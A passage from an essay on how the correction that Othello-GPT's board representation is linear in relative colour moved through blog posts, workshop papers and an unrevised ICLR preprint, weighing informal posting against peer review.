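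A referee could still have objected to the word "essential" without knowing the right labels, because a probe's failure is evidence only about the labels it was trained on. The referee could have suggested "nonlinear in terms of black and white" instead. That wording would have required no new experiment and would still be true today.

Refereeing also missed smaller problems in the correction. The paper appeared at BlackboxNLP, a specialist workshop whose proceedings editors included Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the critical review of probing. Yet it contains the implausibly low accuracies for an untrained network, which a reader could catch by comparing them with the score for always answering "empty".

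### What the published record still reports

The preprint of the ICLR paper was revised in June 2024, fifteen months after Nanda's post and six months after the BlackboxNLP proceedings. Its abstract and conclusion still contain the claim that the representation is nonlinear, and its reference list includes neither correction. The conference's page for the paper also carries the old abstract, so readers who start there find the one claim that failed stated confidently.

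The link in the other direction is clearer, though still gently worded. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) write in the abstract of the proceedings version that prior work "suggests" nonlinear models of the board and that they provide evidence of "a closely related linear representation". A reader could take this to mean that Othello-GPT has two representations, one linear and one nonlinear.

The same paper doesn't cite Nanda's post. It cites forum posts by other people, including one on steering a language model by adding vectors, so the omission was not a general policy against informal sources. The contribution statement credits Nanda with the discovery but doesn't direct readers to the post where he announced it.

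Other researchers' accounts vary too. Hazineh and colleagues write in their abstract that their investigation "reveals" a linear representation of opposing pieces, seven months after the post had reported one. The longer project report contains a fuller acknowledgement, but many readers see only the abstract.

Specialists have mostly adopted the correction anyway. In the 2025 and 2026 work discussed earlier, Garg, Chawla et al., Cao et al. and Lee et al. all probe for relative colour. Vafa et al. cite both labellings. This is a small sample, and people who work closely on the subject are the least likely to be misled by an old abstract.

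Informal publication has the same weakness, since a post is corrected only if its author goes back to it. A forum reader noticed that the post named the wrong layer as the one where the board is complete. The copy on Nanda's website still has the mistake, although another passage in it gives the right layer. Karvonen did correct a mistake in his chess post.

### The case for posting first

The blog post's clearest benefit was that it made the correction public nine months earlier than if Nanda had waited for the proceedings. By the time the refereed version came out, Hazineh and colleagues, whose project grew partly out of the post, had released their replication, and Karvonen had published his chess posts.

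A blog post also has room to show how a result was reached. Nanda wrote that he wished more research did this, and a long section of his post is roughly his working notes turned into prose, including his false starts and the hunch about turns as he first wrote it down. The BlackboxNLP paper introduces the same idea as "Our key insight", which is normal for a paper, but readers can't tell from it how many other ideas came before.

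A labelling that worked on the first attempt is much better evidence than one that worked after fifty failures, but a finished paper can make the two look identical. The notes also record small decisions that a paper might omit. For example, Nanda removed games that contained passes. Black moved on every odd turn in the remaining games, so Nanda's separate probes for odd and even moves separated the two players.

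Nanda's stated doubts were also useful because he attached them to particular claims. His judgements held up. Lee confirmed the probes, which Nanda had trusted, and a commenter found an error of detail, as Nanda had expected. The ICLR paper's "appears to be nonlinear" is also a hedge, but readers can't tell from it which part of the evidence is weak or what result would change the authors' minds.

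Readers who commented on the post did some of what referees usually do. They pointed out the wrong layer and asked what a label on the intervention plots meant, and Nanda admitted that the notation was bad. But commenters choose what to discuss, and most of the discussion was about what the result implied for larger networks. Nobody in the thread reported rerunning the probes.

### The case against it

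The post's most obvious weakness was the lack of a systematic test of the edits. The BlackboxNLP paper added one six months later, but only because Lee was willing to rerun all the experiments. Nobody has to run such a test for a blog post, whereas a referee can refuse to accept a paper without one.

Nanda later described the paper as more rigorous than the post, though "much terser and less fun", and recommended both. His comparison is fair for Othello, but the refereed version isn't always more complete. Karvonen's chess paper left out his best evidence for relative colour.

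A harder objection is that unsuccessful attempts tend to be forgotten. Nanda warned against generalising from his one example and thought he "got pretty lucky" with how fruitful the project was. When a commenter said the post made them want to work faster, he replied that he had since tried similar experiments with much less success. He also doubted whether beginners should follow his advice, because it takes experience to know which checks can be skipped. He was fairly confident that he "hadn't entirely built a tower of lies" because the probe results were strong.

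People still discuss the Othello and chess posts because their main results survived, so the posts can't show how reliable fast, informal research usually is. A post that reported a false pattern in some neuron would probably have disappeared without a correction. Likewise, one wrong claim in one accepted paper doesn't give an error rate for conference refereeing. The two cases show that a blog post can contain a sound correction and that a good conference can accept an overstatement, but they give no reason to trust an unfamiliar blog post over an unfamiliar paper.

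Nanda also already had a reputation for his work on interpretability, and he could get comments from Olah and from the people he was correcting. A stranger with the same result might have waited much longer for anyone to take it seriously. Nanda's advantage was personal rather than institutional, since he described the post as a personal project and the BlackboxNLP paper lists him as independent. Karvonen went from independent blog posts to a refereed paper, which suggests that a famous name isn't essential, although he was extending a result that readers had already accepted.

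Public code reduces this dependence on reputation. Nanda released a notebook with the post, and the network was already available, so a sceptical reader could train a linear probe on one player's moves and see whether it worked. This only helps readers with the skill to run the experiment, and it would help much less with a result about a large private model.

The objection with the least satisfactory answer is that blog posts are hard to find and cite. Nanda ended his post by asking readers how to cite a blog post. His suggested entry leaves the journal blank and gives the title as "Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Model", but the post's actual title ends in "World Representation". Even people who read forums can miss a correction. *Large language models learn to represent the world* was written by someone who admitted to not having followed later work.

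Turning the post into a refereed paper gave other papers a stable record to cite, but it didn't help readers who begin with the original paper and have no reason to look for a second one. Li and colleagues could have reached most of those readers by adding one sentence about relative colour to the June 2024 revision.
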